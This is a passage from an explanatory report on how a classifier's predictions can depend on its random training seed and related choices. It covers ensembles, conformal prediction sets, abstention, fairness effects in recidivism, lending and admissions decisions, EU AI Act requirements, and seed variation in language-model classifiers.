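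Agreement between independent runs shows at least that the answer doesn't depend on the seed. Agreement between two networks from the same co-distillation run is weaker evidence, because training penalized them for disagreeing. Even independent runs can learn the same misleading feature, because they use the same data. Apicella and colleagues also found differences in features between networks, so a unanimous vote doesn't mean that the networks share one justification.

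### Training and running costs

The methods divide their computation differently between training and use. The table shows the computation each requires relative to one ordinary network, assuming that training time is proportional to the number of records and that subbagging trains each model on two thirds of the records.

| Method | Training | Each prediction | Disagreement it can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
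| Ensemble of five | 5× | 5× | Between separate runs |
| Dropout with 128 passes | 1× | 128× | Around one solution |
| Weight averaging | about 1× | 1× | None |
| Distillation from two networks | 3× | 1× | None, if only the final network is used |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 1× | None, if only one network is used |
| Subbagging with 320 models | about 213× | 320× | Between runs on different subsets |

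Dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble but can take more to use. Ovadia and colleagues ran the network 128 times per photograph, though a developer could choose fewer passes. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and storage of a single network, but with enough hardware the networks can train and run in parallel, so the developer need not wait five times as long.

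If running five networks for every prediction takes too much computation, a developer can train all five once, measure the churn on a test set and deploy only one. Users can then learn how often predictions change on average, but they get no warning when the five networks would disagree on their own case.

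## What do prediction sets and abstention guarantee for a single case?

A classifier can list all the classes that might be correct instead of naming one, or it can abstain, which means giving no answer. Both options come with mathematical guarantees, and a developer needs only one trained network to produce the lists. But the guarantee for lists is about how often they contain the correct class, and another training run may produce a different list for the same case.

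### How split conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a prediction set, a list of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The split version has five steps:

- Train the network, and do not change it afterwards.
- Collect n labelled cases that played no part in training, known as calibration cases. (They serve to set a threshold here, not to correct confidence scores.)
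- Give each of these cases a score that is high when the network assigns little probability to the correct class. A simple choice is one minus that probability.
- Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the acceptable share of misses.
- For a new case, compute a score for every possible class, and put a class in the set if its score is no higher than the threshold.

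With 999 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.82. The prediction set then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.18. If the network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", the set contains "cat" and "dog".

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that a conformal prediction set contains the correct class with probability at least 1 − α. The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition.

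This works because nothing distinguishes the new case from the 999 calibration cases. If the score of its correct class is ranked together with the calibration scores and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set includes the correct class exactly when that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

The argument does not depend on how good the network is. A poor network also reaches 90%, but its sets have to be larger.

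### An average over calibration sets and cases

The 90% is an average in two ways. First, it averages over the calibration cases a developer might have drawn. Once the developer has set a threshold, the true coverage (the share of new cases whose set contains the correct class) may be above or below 90%. Its standard deviation is about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), or 0.95 percentage points with 999 calibration cases. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports larger standard deviations for smaller datasets, from 1.1 to 2.4 points at a 90% target, over 20 random splits of exam questions in eight subjects. These figures are for measured coverage, so they also include chance variation from the finite test set.

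Second, and more importantly for an individual, the 90% is an average over new cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a method with 95% coverage could fail for every patient under 25. If these patients made up 4% of the total, 99% coverage for everyone else would still give 95% overall.

In a small experiment, *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies the split method to artificial data in which outcomes are noisier, and so harder to predict, for some groups than for others. Here the method predicts a range of numbers instead of a list of classes, and every range has the same width. Coverage is therefore too high for the less noisy groups and too low for the noisier ones.

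No method can guarantee useful coverage for every case without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method is meant to provide 90% coverage for every input, whatever the distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, if every exact combination of features has zero probability of recurring, the method must include each class, right or wrong, with at least 90% probability for every input. With 1,000 classes, its sets would contain at least 900 on average. A developer could do as well by ignoring the input and listing all the classes 90% of the time and none otherwise.

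To prove this, take any patient x and any diagnosis y, and imagine a second world in which one patient in a million is an exact copy of x and always has diagnosis y. For the guarantee to hold there, the method must include y for patient x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of 999 patients would contain such a copy less than 0.1% of the time, so the method almost always receives the same data as it would in the original world. It must therefore include y almost as often in the original world. The difference shrinks to zero as the copies become rarer, and the same argument applies to every other diagnosis.

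Coverage for individuals can still be good in practice. If similar patients have similar outcomes, for example, a method can approach the target coverage for each patient as the data grow. The result rules out only a guarantee that needs no such assumption.

Barber and colleagues show that guaranteeing 95% coverage for every possible group that contains at least 10% of patients is essentially no easier than guaranteeing 99.5% coverage overall, which usually requires very large prediction sets.

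Developers can guarantee coverage for a few groups chosen in advance by computing a separate threshold for each. At a 90% target, each group needs at least nine calibration cases, because with fewer, every prediction set has to include every class. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extend such guarantees to groups that overlap. For a single patient, the guarantee is still only an average over the group.

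### Different sets from different runs

If a developer trains two networks and calibrates each one, both meet the target, but they can return different sets for the same case. In the example above, the first network's set for the photograph was cat and dog. A second network might give 0.55 for "fox", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.15 for "cat", and have a threshold of 0.80. Its set would then contain the classes with a probability of at least 0.20, which are fox and dog.

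The two sets can even have no class in common. At least one of them then misses the correct class, so with 90% coverage this can happen in at most 20% of cases. Those cases could all belong to one small group, as with confident contradictions between calibrated networks.

In the example with two medical findings, the prediction sets depend heavily on the target. Networks A and B each give 70% to one diagnosis and 30% to the other. With a target of 65% and many calibration cases, each network's set contains only its preferred diagnosis, and the two sets contradict each other for half of the patients. With a target of 90%, both networks' sets contain "ill" and "healthy" for every patient. The sets now agree and always contain the correct diagnosis, but they don't help the doctor decide which one it is.

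Prediction sets can change even if the network stays the same. In *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026) used the same ImageNet predictions but drew the calibration cases twice. The two resulting classifiers returned the same set for only 65% of photographs. Part of the difference came from a random number that their scoring method uses for each case. With that number fixed, agreement rose to 87%.

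One proposed method rounds the threshold up to the next point on a grid that all users share, so that two calibrations usually give exactly the same threshold. On ImageNet, the thresholds matched 87% of the time, and the sets became about 17% larger. The sets grow much more when there is little data. In a test with four hospitals of 123 to 303 patients each, they contained on average 1.7 to 1.9 of the two possible diagnoses. The method also requires everyone to use the same trained network. It does not make two training runs agree, because a new seed changes the scores as well as the threshold.

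Some recent experiments do retrain the network. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests several methods on noisy images with five classifiers per dataset. The standard deviation of coverage across classifiers was up to 4.1 points for one method and up to 3.1 for the others. GPU training was not exactly repeatable, and when the researchers retrained the CIFAR networks with the same seeds, average coverage over the five networks changed by up to about three points for some methods.

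Other designs make the seed's effect harder to isolate. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses 50 seeds, but each seed also selects new calibration cases, and the classifiers are ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks. *TRACE* (2026) compares methods for predicting numerical values, and its 20 repetitions vary both the data split and the starting weights. For some methods, the size of the predicted region varied widely on the harder datasets.

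Methods for getting closer to individual coverage tend to be less stable. They often set the threshold for a case mainly from similar calibration cases, which leaves less data for each threshold. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) reports that the size of these methods' prediction sets depends especially strongly on which calibration cases the developer happened to draw.

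Coverage and set size do not show how often two runs disagree about a case. A developer has to compare the two runs' sets case by case to find out, as with churn.

### Coverage after a distribution shift

The guarantee fails when new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases, because they are then no longer exchangeable. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests five conventional models for detecting chronic kidney disease. Four met a 90% coverage target on patients from the original dataset. On hospital patients from another database, coverage was 57 to 76 points lower. For a random forest, it fell from 96.7% to about 21%.

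In the experiments with noisy images, the target was 80% coverage. With a threshold from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, coverage under one strong level of noise was only about 30%. A threshold suited to the noisy images raised coverage to almost 80%, but the average set grew from 0.85 classes to about five of the ten. A user could not have seen from the original sets that they were far too small.

### Abstention and error

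A developer can also let the classifier abstain when its confidence score is low. Suppose a calibrated network assigns 99% confidence to 500 cases, 90% to 300, and 60% to 200.

| Cases answered | Expected errors | Error rate among answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% |
| The 800 most confident | 35 | 4.4% |
| The 500 most confident | 5 | 1.0% |

Reducing errors by abstaining more often leaves more people without an answer. Researchers often call the share of answered cases "coverage", but they also use that word for a different quantity, how often a prediction set contains the correct class.

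Prediction sets can also be used to decide when to abstain, by answering only when the set contains a single class. But the 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. Suppose that of 1,000 sets, 600 contain one class, 400 contain two, and 900 contain the correct class. If all 400 two-class sets contain the correct class, only 500 of the 600 single-class sets do, so 83% of the answers are correct.

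Abstaining when confidence is low reduces errors but misses many brittle predictions. Catching those requires comparing separate training runs and abstaining when they disagree.

### Selective ensembles

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proposes an ensemble that abstains when its networks are too divided. The developer trains several networks with different seeds and counts the votes for the two most popular classes. The developer then uses a statistical test to calculate the probability that fair coin flips would give a split at least this uneven in either direction. If that probability is at most 5%, the ensemble returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains.

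With ten networks, the ensemble answers on a vote of 9 to 1, because ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly with a probability of 22/1,024, or 2.1%. It abstains on a vote of 8 to 2, where the probability is 112/1,024, or 10.9%. An ensemble of five networks can never pass the test, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 6.25%.

The mode is the class that the largest share of all possible training runs would predict for a case. For every case, a newly trained selective ensemble has at most a 5% probability of returning a class other than the mode. This guarantee does not ensure that the mode is correct.

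The guarantee also counts abstentions as successes. The following table gives the probabilities for ten networks and two classes.

| Runs that predict the mode | Ensemble returns the mode | Ensemble abstains | Ensemble returns the other class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.4% | almost never |
| 95% | 91.4% | 8.6% | almost never |
| 80% | 37.6% | 62.4% | almost never |
| 55% | 2.3% | 97.2% | 0.5% |

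In the last row, the ensemble rarely answers, but when it does, it gives the minority prediction about one time in six. A user who receives an answer therefore cannot conclude that it is the mode with 95% probability. That probability also depends on how many cases split the networks this evenly.

Two selective ensembles will hardly ever give opposite answers. With two classes and ten networks per ensemble, the probability is at most about 0.02%, which occurs when the runs are evenly split between the classes. But whether an ensemble abstains can depend on the seed, so one may answer where the other abstains. If 80% of runs predict the same class, this happens 47% of the time, whereas two single networks would disagree 32% of the time.

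Black and colleagues prove an upper bound that covers such differences. Averaged over cases, the probability that two selective ensembles give different results is at most 2(a + b), where a is the significance level of the test and b is the maximum abstention rate. With a significance level of 5% and a maximum abstention rate of 4%, the bound is 18%.

In tests on seven datasets, including credit applications, seizure recordings, drug doses and images of colon tissue, selective ensembles never contradicted each other, if abstentions don't count as contradictions. Among single networks that differed only in their starting weights, at least two disagreed on 57% of test cases in a small German credit dataset and on 4% to 10% in the others.

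| Networks | Abstentions, German credit | Abstentions, other six datasets | Accuracy of the answers, German credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | no answers |
| 10 | 29% | 2.6–5.9% | 81% |
| 15 | 21% | 1.8–4.2% | 80% |
| 20 | 17% | 1.4–3.6% | 80% |

An ordinary ensemble that answered every German credit case was wrong about a quarter of the time. Abstaining on the cases where the networks disagreed removed harder-than-average cases, but about a fifth of the remaining answers were still wrong.

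A developer can combine the two approaches by calibrating prediction sets on an ensemble's average output, because the conformal guarantee holds for any score. Averaging should make the sets depend less on the seed, and calibration ensures that they contain the correct class often enough. Neither step guarantees that a second ensemble would produce the same set.

### Uneven abstention between groups

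A low overall abstention rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose only 80% of runs agree on 2% of the majority's cases and 10% of a minority's, and all runs agree on the rest. A selective ensemble of ten networks would abstain on 1.2% of the majority's cases and 6.2% of the minority's. If the minority makes up a tenth of the population, the overall rate is 1.7%.

Equal coverage does not prevent one group from getting more abstentions than another. If outcomes are harder to predict for one group, a separate threshold can raise its coverage to 90%, but only by making its prediction sets larger. With two classes, a larger set contains both and is effectively an abstention, so the group gets fewer wrong answers but more abstentions. A developer who checks only coverage would not notice the difference.

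Researchers have begun to examine how such comparisons depend on the developer's choices. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) cites work by Broden and colleagues that combines conformal prediction with a multiverse analysis of coverage within groups. A multiverse analysis repeats a study under many reasonable choices to see whether its conclusion changes. Cooper and colleagues also use abstention in their fairness experiments.

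How an abstention affects a person depends on what happens next. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight for cases where models disagree. If the reviewer has useful information the network lacked, such as a second scan, the decision may improve. But if an abstention delays a loan or counts as a rejection, the applicant is no better off than if the network had turned them down.

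## What happens to people whose outcome depends on the training run?

Courts, lenders, hospitals and universities use classifiers to make or support decisions about people. If a prediction is brittle, a person's outcome can depend on the random seed, as in the German credit experiment by Black, Leino and Fredrikson.

Most other research on consequential decisions has varied the training data, the computer's arithmetic or the choice among near-equal models, without isolating the effect of a neural network's seed. The results show how conflicting predictions affect people, but not how many of the conflicts come from the seed.

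### Near-equal models of recidivism

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied linear classifiers that predict whether someone will commit another crime. These models compare a weighted sum of a person's features with a threshold. The researchers found the most accurate linear classifier for a dataset, then used an exact optimization method, rather than varying a random seed, to search all the linear classifiers that were nearly as accurate.

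A small example from their paper shows what such a search can find. Two yes-or-no features divide 100 people into four groups of 25, and no linear classifier can get more than three of the groups right. Four classifiers reach this maximum:

| Features present | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Second only | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
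| First only | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Both | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

All four models are 75% accurate, but each gets a different group entirely wrong (in bold). Whoever chooses the model therefore chooses which 25 people get a wrong prediction. Any two models disagree about 50 people, and for each of the 100 people, at least one model disagrees with the others.

Marx and colleagues found the same effect in real data on US defendants, which the news organization ProPublica had collected to examine a risk tool called COMPAS. They considered all linear classifiers up to one percentage point less accurate than the best one. Switching to one of these could change over 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one of them. Because the search covered all such classifiers, these figures do not depend on how many models the researchers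 trained. But the search also included classifiers that ordinary training might never produce.

Some groups may be more exposed than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that, for predictions of rearrest, ambiguity was 39% among African Americans, 49% among white people and 98% among Hispanic people. Group size may explain part of the difference, because predictions can change for most members of a small group with almost no effect on a model's overall score.

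### How likely a reversal is

To measure how likely a reversal is, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, used self-consistency (the chance that two models agree about a person) instead of ambiguity. They varied the training data by drawing 101 random samples with replacement, and trained a random forest on each. (Forests also make random choices of their own, which may have added to the variation.)

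On the COMPAS data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means more than 18% of the forests predicted a different outcome for them than the majority did. For nearly a quarter of the people, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so the forests were almost evenly split.

The usual fairness measures do not reveal such splits because they compare error rates between groups, often for a single model. Suppose a model wrongly predicts reoffending for 20% of the harmless people in each of two groups. In the first group, every training run makes this error about the same 20% of people. In the second, the errors fall on a different random 20% in each run. The error rates are equal, but self-consistency is 1 for everyone in the first group and 0.68 for everyone in the second. In Old Adult, a benchmark for predicting income, Cooper and colleagues found that predictions were less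 consistent for men than for women.

They also found that, once they took arbitrariness into account, most of the benchmarks they tested were close to fair by the usual measures, even without any method to make them fairer. Some published improvements in fairness may therefore have corrected a gap that was mostly variation between models. This result concerns gaps in error rates on benchmark data, so it does not show that courts or banks treat people fairly.

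### When near-equal models mostly agree

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) argue that worst-case analysis can make the problem look more severe than it is. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built new linear scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for risk factors, and required that a worse value on any factor never lower a person's score. They ran the search from ten different seeds, looking for models whose loss was within 0.01 of the best and whose error rates differed little between groups.

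This produced 78 models. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, although they gave quite different weights to the same factors. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Accuracy alone guarantees much less agreement. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total number of disagreements is therefore highest when the errors are spread evenly over people. The basic scoring system is about 65% accurate. At that accuracy, with errors spread evenly, 35% of the models would be wrong about each person, and two models would agree only about 54% of the time. The observed agreement was much higher because the models mostly made the same errors. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements on the models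 may have contributed to this.

The contrast with Marx and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because 91% is an average over pairs of models. If all 78 models agree about nearly 70% of people, each of the other 30% or so would get a different prediction from at least one model. That 30% is the figure to compare with 44% on the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo also acknowledge that their search may have missed near-equal models that would reverse more predictions.

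They propose resolving such conflicts by giving each person the lowest score that any of the models assigns. This policy predicts reoffending only if all 78 models do. The table compares it with RisCanvi and the basic scoring system on the people released in 2019.

| | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend | Reoffenders predicted not to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
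| Basic scoring system | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with the basic system, the policy would spare about 200 of these people a wrong prediction of reoffending and miss about 77 more who did reoffend. Singh and Castillo justify this trade by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. But the result depends on the number of models, since each additional model can lower a person's score but never raise it. An institution would have to fix the set of models in advance, because otherwise it could make the policy as lenient as it liked by adding models.

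### Whether human reviewers pass the conflict on

RisCanvi supports decisions by prison staff and judges, and many other institutions also leave the final decision to a person. If reviewers do not follow the score closely, conflicts between models may have little effect on outcomes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university.

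Researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on applications from a single year and the other on applications from that year and the year before. The models (ensembles of decision trees) were about equally good at ranking applicants, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on one validation set. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one model's score for each application, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

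Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow consistently with the gap between the scores. When Lee and colleagues divided applicants by the size and direction of the gap, three of the twelve subgroups showed significant effects, but in two of those three the higher score was associated with fewer admissions.

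The experiment rules out a large effect, but the effect could still be big enough to matter to applicants. The margin of error includes an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points in the admission rate. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of that size would raise their chances by about a quarter.

The setting also made a strong effect unlikely. Experienced officers read essays and recommendation letters. The university presented the score as a rough guide and did not use it as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers largely ignored the score or gave it weight but discounted small differences.

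Reviewers elsewhere have followed scores more closely. Lee and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences. Singh and Castillo mention reports that prosecutors in Catalonia have cited a high RisCanvi score to oppose parole even after prison staff had lowered the score and explained why. Human review can reduce the effect of a brittle prediction, but an institution has to check whether its own reviewers do so.

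### The same model on another processor

A decision can change even if the institution never retrains its model. Zhang and Chu kept the trained models, the records and the thresholds fixed and varied how the computer did the arithmetic. They used public data on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions, and measured changes in both decisions and fairness audit results.

One of their models, a language model with 4 billion weights, made 204,204 yes-or-no decisions. Strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as 64-bit arithmetic on three GPUs. A faster setting, which rounds the numbers in each multiplication to about three significant digits, changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both, so who was affected depended on the hardware and software.

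All these cases were close to the threshold, and the 41 changes made up only 0.02% of the decisions, far fewer than retraining usually changes. But such changes may affect some groups more than others. On an Apple processor, the default arithmetic changed 31 decisions made by a small neural network that predicts employment, all in the same direction. Of those 31 decisions, 27 were about men, although men made up only 54% of the people just below the threshold. Because there were so few cases, Zhang and Chu present this as an illustration of how one-sided rounding works, not as evidence of a disparity.

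Changing only the arithmetic did not change the result of any planned fairness test. Results did change under the cheaper settings that companies use to run large models, which can also round the weights. A 24-billion-weight language model, used to classify people as employed or not employed, selected 45% of them under strict arithmetic and 54% with an 8-bit setting. The gap between the selection rates of men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the model passed a test with a 5-point limit that it had failed under strict arithmetic.

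This does not show that the 8-bit version is fairer. When Zhang and Chu adjusted its threshold so that it selected as many people as the strict version, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed again. They recommend that auditors list the permitted settings before the test and report the range of results across them. Otherwise a company could pass an audit by choosing a favourable setting.

### Is a decision wrong because another model would reverse it?

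Ganesh and colleagues summarize a common concern, which is that decisions about people lack adequate justification if the developer chose arbitrarily among equally good models. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

- An institution that denies someone a loan, a job or parole owes that person a justification.
- Its justification is that it used the most accurate model available.
- Another model was equally accurate and would have decided in the person's favour.
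- Accuracy therefore does not justify using the first model instead of the second.
- If nothing else justifies that choice, the institution has wronged the person.

As it stands, the argument implies that nearly every decision is wrong. In the four-group example, everyone can point to an equally accurate model that would have reversed their prediction, including the 75 people whom the chosen model classified correctly. The argument is more convincing when a large share of equally good models would reverse the decision. If 45 of 100 training runs would approve a loan application, the rejection has little support beyond the choice of seed. If only one would, the applicant's data explain the rejection much better than the seed does. Self-consistency is therefore a better measure for this argument than ambiguity.

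One could also argue that an institution only has to justify its procedure, not each outcome. Exams need a pass mark, and someone who scores just below it has no valid complaint merely because a slightly lower pass mark would have been equally reasonable. A lottery for scarce school places can be fair even though the children who win places deserve them no more than those who don't.

But those procedures are public, and the people affected can see how they work. A developer who trains one network in effect holds an unannounced lottery, and the applicants do not know their odds. A lottery is also harder to defend when nothing is scarce. A school with 50 places has to turn some children away, but a parole board can release every prisoner who poses little risk. When there is no such limit, resolving doubt in the person's favour seems easier to justify than leaving the decision to chance.

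Another reply is that human decisions are inconsistent too, so replacing the classifier with a loan officer would not remove the arbitrariness. This is a good reason not to hold classifiers to a standard that no human meets. But a lender can check a classifier much more easily than a loan officer, by training another network and seeing whether the answer changes. If checking is affordable and the decision is serious, the lender has less excuse for not knowing that a rejection was a near-tie.

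### One arbitrary rejection or ten

Creel and Hellman replied in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision may not wrong anyone. In their view, it becomes a wrong when the same decision is repeated across institutions and shuts a person out of a range of opportunities.

Suppose 40% of training runs would produce a network that rejects a certain applicant, who applies to ten lenders. If each lender trains its own network with its own seed, the probability that all ten reject the applicant is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If all ten buy the same network, that probability is 40%. The average number of rejections is four in both cases, but the applicant is far more likely to end up with no loan when the lenders share a network.

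This conflicts with the remedies for brittle predictions. Suppose now that 60% of runs would reject the applicant. If ten lenders each train their own network, all ten reject the applicant only 0.6% of the time. If each lender instead makes its decisions more stable by following the majority of a large ensemble, all ten will almost certainly reject the applicant, even though they share no networks.

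Gur-Arieh and Lee, cited by Ganesh and colleagues, propose favouring consistency when the question is factual or only one institution decides, and diversity when the question involves value judgements or several institutions decide. By this rule, a hospital's diagnoses should be stable, but employers in an industry should not all rank job applicants in the same way. Diversity helps only if institutions use different models, so the existence of many near-equal models would not help a loan applicant if every lender bought the same one.

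### Choosing a fairer model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas pointed out in 2022 that multiplicity also lets a developer choose, from many equally accurate models, one that treats groups more equally or is easier to understand. This freedom makes the developer responsible for the choice. In the four-group example, suppose one group consists mostly of people from a disadvantaged minority. A developer who chose the model that errs on that group could not defend the choice on grounds of accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues mention later work on US law that suggests companies should search for less discriminatory models.

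In Singh and Castillo's search, the basic scoring system's rate of wrong predictions of reoffending differed between groups by as much as 30 points on the training data. The lowest-score policy, which used the fairer models, reduced this gap to 14 points. On the people released in 2019, however, the basic system's largest gap in error rates was only about 6 points, which left little room for improvement. The size of a gap on one dataset can therefore be a poor guide to its size on another.

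Zhang and Chu cite earlier research that found large differences in group fairness between training runs and traced them to training randomness. A developer who keeps the run with the smallest gap in fairness between groups may just be keeping a lucky one. Jordan's test with split held-out data could reveal this.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in education, employment, essential services and recidivism assessment. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity could help providers comply with three of its requirements:

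- Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life.
- Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation for the authorities, which must cover the system's accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons".
- Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, which must describe performance for specific persons or groups "when appropriate".

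Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that providers have to report performance for individuals, but they omit the words "or groups of persons" when quoting the last two provisions. Because of those words, a provider could argue that accuracy figures for groups, such as women or older applicants, are enough. None of the three provisions mentions retraining, seeds or conflicts between models.

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that the provider train a set of models with comparable accuracy and give deployers a tool that shows how much the models disagree about a person. The conflict ratio is the share of models that give the minority answer, from 0 if all agree to 0.5 if they are evenly split. They also advise deployers to involve a human when the ratio is high, which they acknowledge goes beyond deployers' current obligations.

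The conflict ratio measures agreement between models, while Annex IV calls for information about accuracy. With two classes and a conflict ratio c, the share of models that are right about a person is either c or 1 − c. At 0.5, half of the models must be wrong, so the ratio shows a limit on performance. At 0, the models are either all correct or all wrong, and the ratio cannot show which.

The result also depends on which models count as comparable. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was about 78% accurate. A rejected applicant has a weaker complaint if the model that would have approved them is right only 68% of the time. A provider trying to identify arbitrary decisions would need a narrower tolerance.

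The number of models need not be large. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for the full set of more than two million near-equal trees. Varying the training data mattered more. When the researchers trained every tree on the same records and varied only the settings and the seed, they missed many of the conflicts. Training a single decision tree involves few random choices, though, so varying the seed would probably reveal more conflicts between neural networks.

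Providers have until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, to comply with the high-risk rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Technical standards will matter a great deal, because providers who follow them are presumed to comply. The standards were still in preparation when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, and it was unclear whether they would cover performance for individuals.

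### What the affected person learns

Under Articles 11 and 13, the information goes to authorities and deployers, and the proposal would also give the conflict ratio to deployers. Neither the articles nor the proposal gives this information to the person the decision concerns. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions, but it does not mention what other models would have predicted.

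Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. To do either, a person would first need to know that the models conflict. Singh and Castillo note that prisoners usually cannot see the scoring rule and lack the resources to challenge it. They describe their lowest-score policy as a built-in appeal because it automatically gives prisoners the result a successful objection would have achieved.

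An explanation based on one model can make a brittle decision look better supported than it is. A lender might tell an applicant that their application was rejected because of a short credit history. That may accurately describe how the deployed network reached its answer. But if the networks from 45 of 100 training runs would have approved the same application, the applicant also needs that number to judge whether to contest the decision or apply elsewhere.

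## Do classifiers built on large language models have the same problem?

Many classifiers that now moderate comments, screen documents or grade essays are language models, which learn to predict text before they are given a classification task. Their labels can also depend on the random seed. Developers build these classifiers in stages, so there is more than one seed, and some variation arises only when the finished model answers.

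A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next or missing tokens in a huge collection of text. A developer can then fine-tune it on labelled examples, or leave the weights alone and write a prompt such as "Is this comment toxic? Answer yes or no." A label can change at four layers:

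| Layer | What can vary | What a test requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Starting weights, order of the text | Another pretraining run |
| Fine-tuning | Order of the examples, starting weights of any added layer | Another fine-tuning run |
| Prompt | Equivalent wordings of the instruction | More requests to the same model |
| Answer | Random choice of tokens, rounding | The same request again |

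### Why developers rarely repeat pretraining

Randomness in pretraining takes the most computation to test. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of the text. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT by then, but most used one of a few published copies, so it was often unclear whether a finding held for the training procedure or only for one copy. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new ones. It beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage, although differences in the training setup may explain this.

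BERT is tiny compared with today's largest models. Frontier model developers normally complete one full pretraining run per model, because a second would cost about as much and probably produce a model of similar average quality. Single runs are common even in research on pretraining. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one run per configuration in its main experiments because of computing costs. It adds two more seeds for one configuration, and the three runs averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% accuracy across tasks. The method's benefit on these tasks was stable across seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

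Companies that fine-tune the same pretrained model all inherit the result of one pretraining seed. If that seed led the model to misread a certain dialect, for example, their classifiers may all make the same mistake, much like the ten lenders who bought one network.

### Small models pretrained ten times

The best evidence on individual answers comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Within each size, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The only two outliers were runs of the largest model, and both had sudden jumps in the loss during training.

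The answers to individual questions were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

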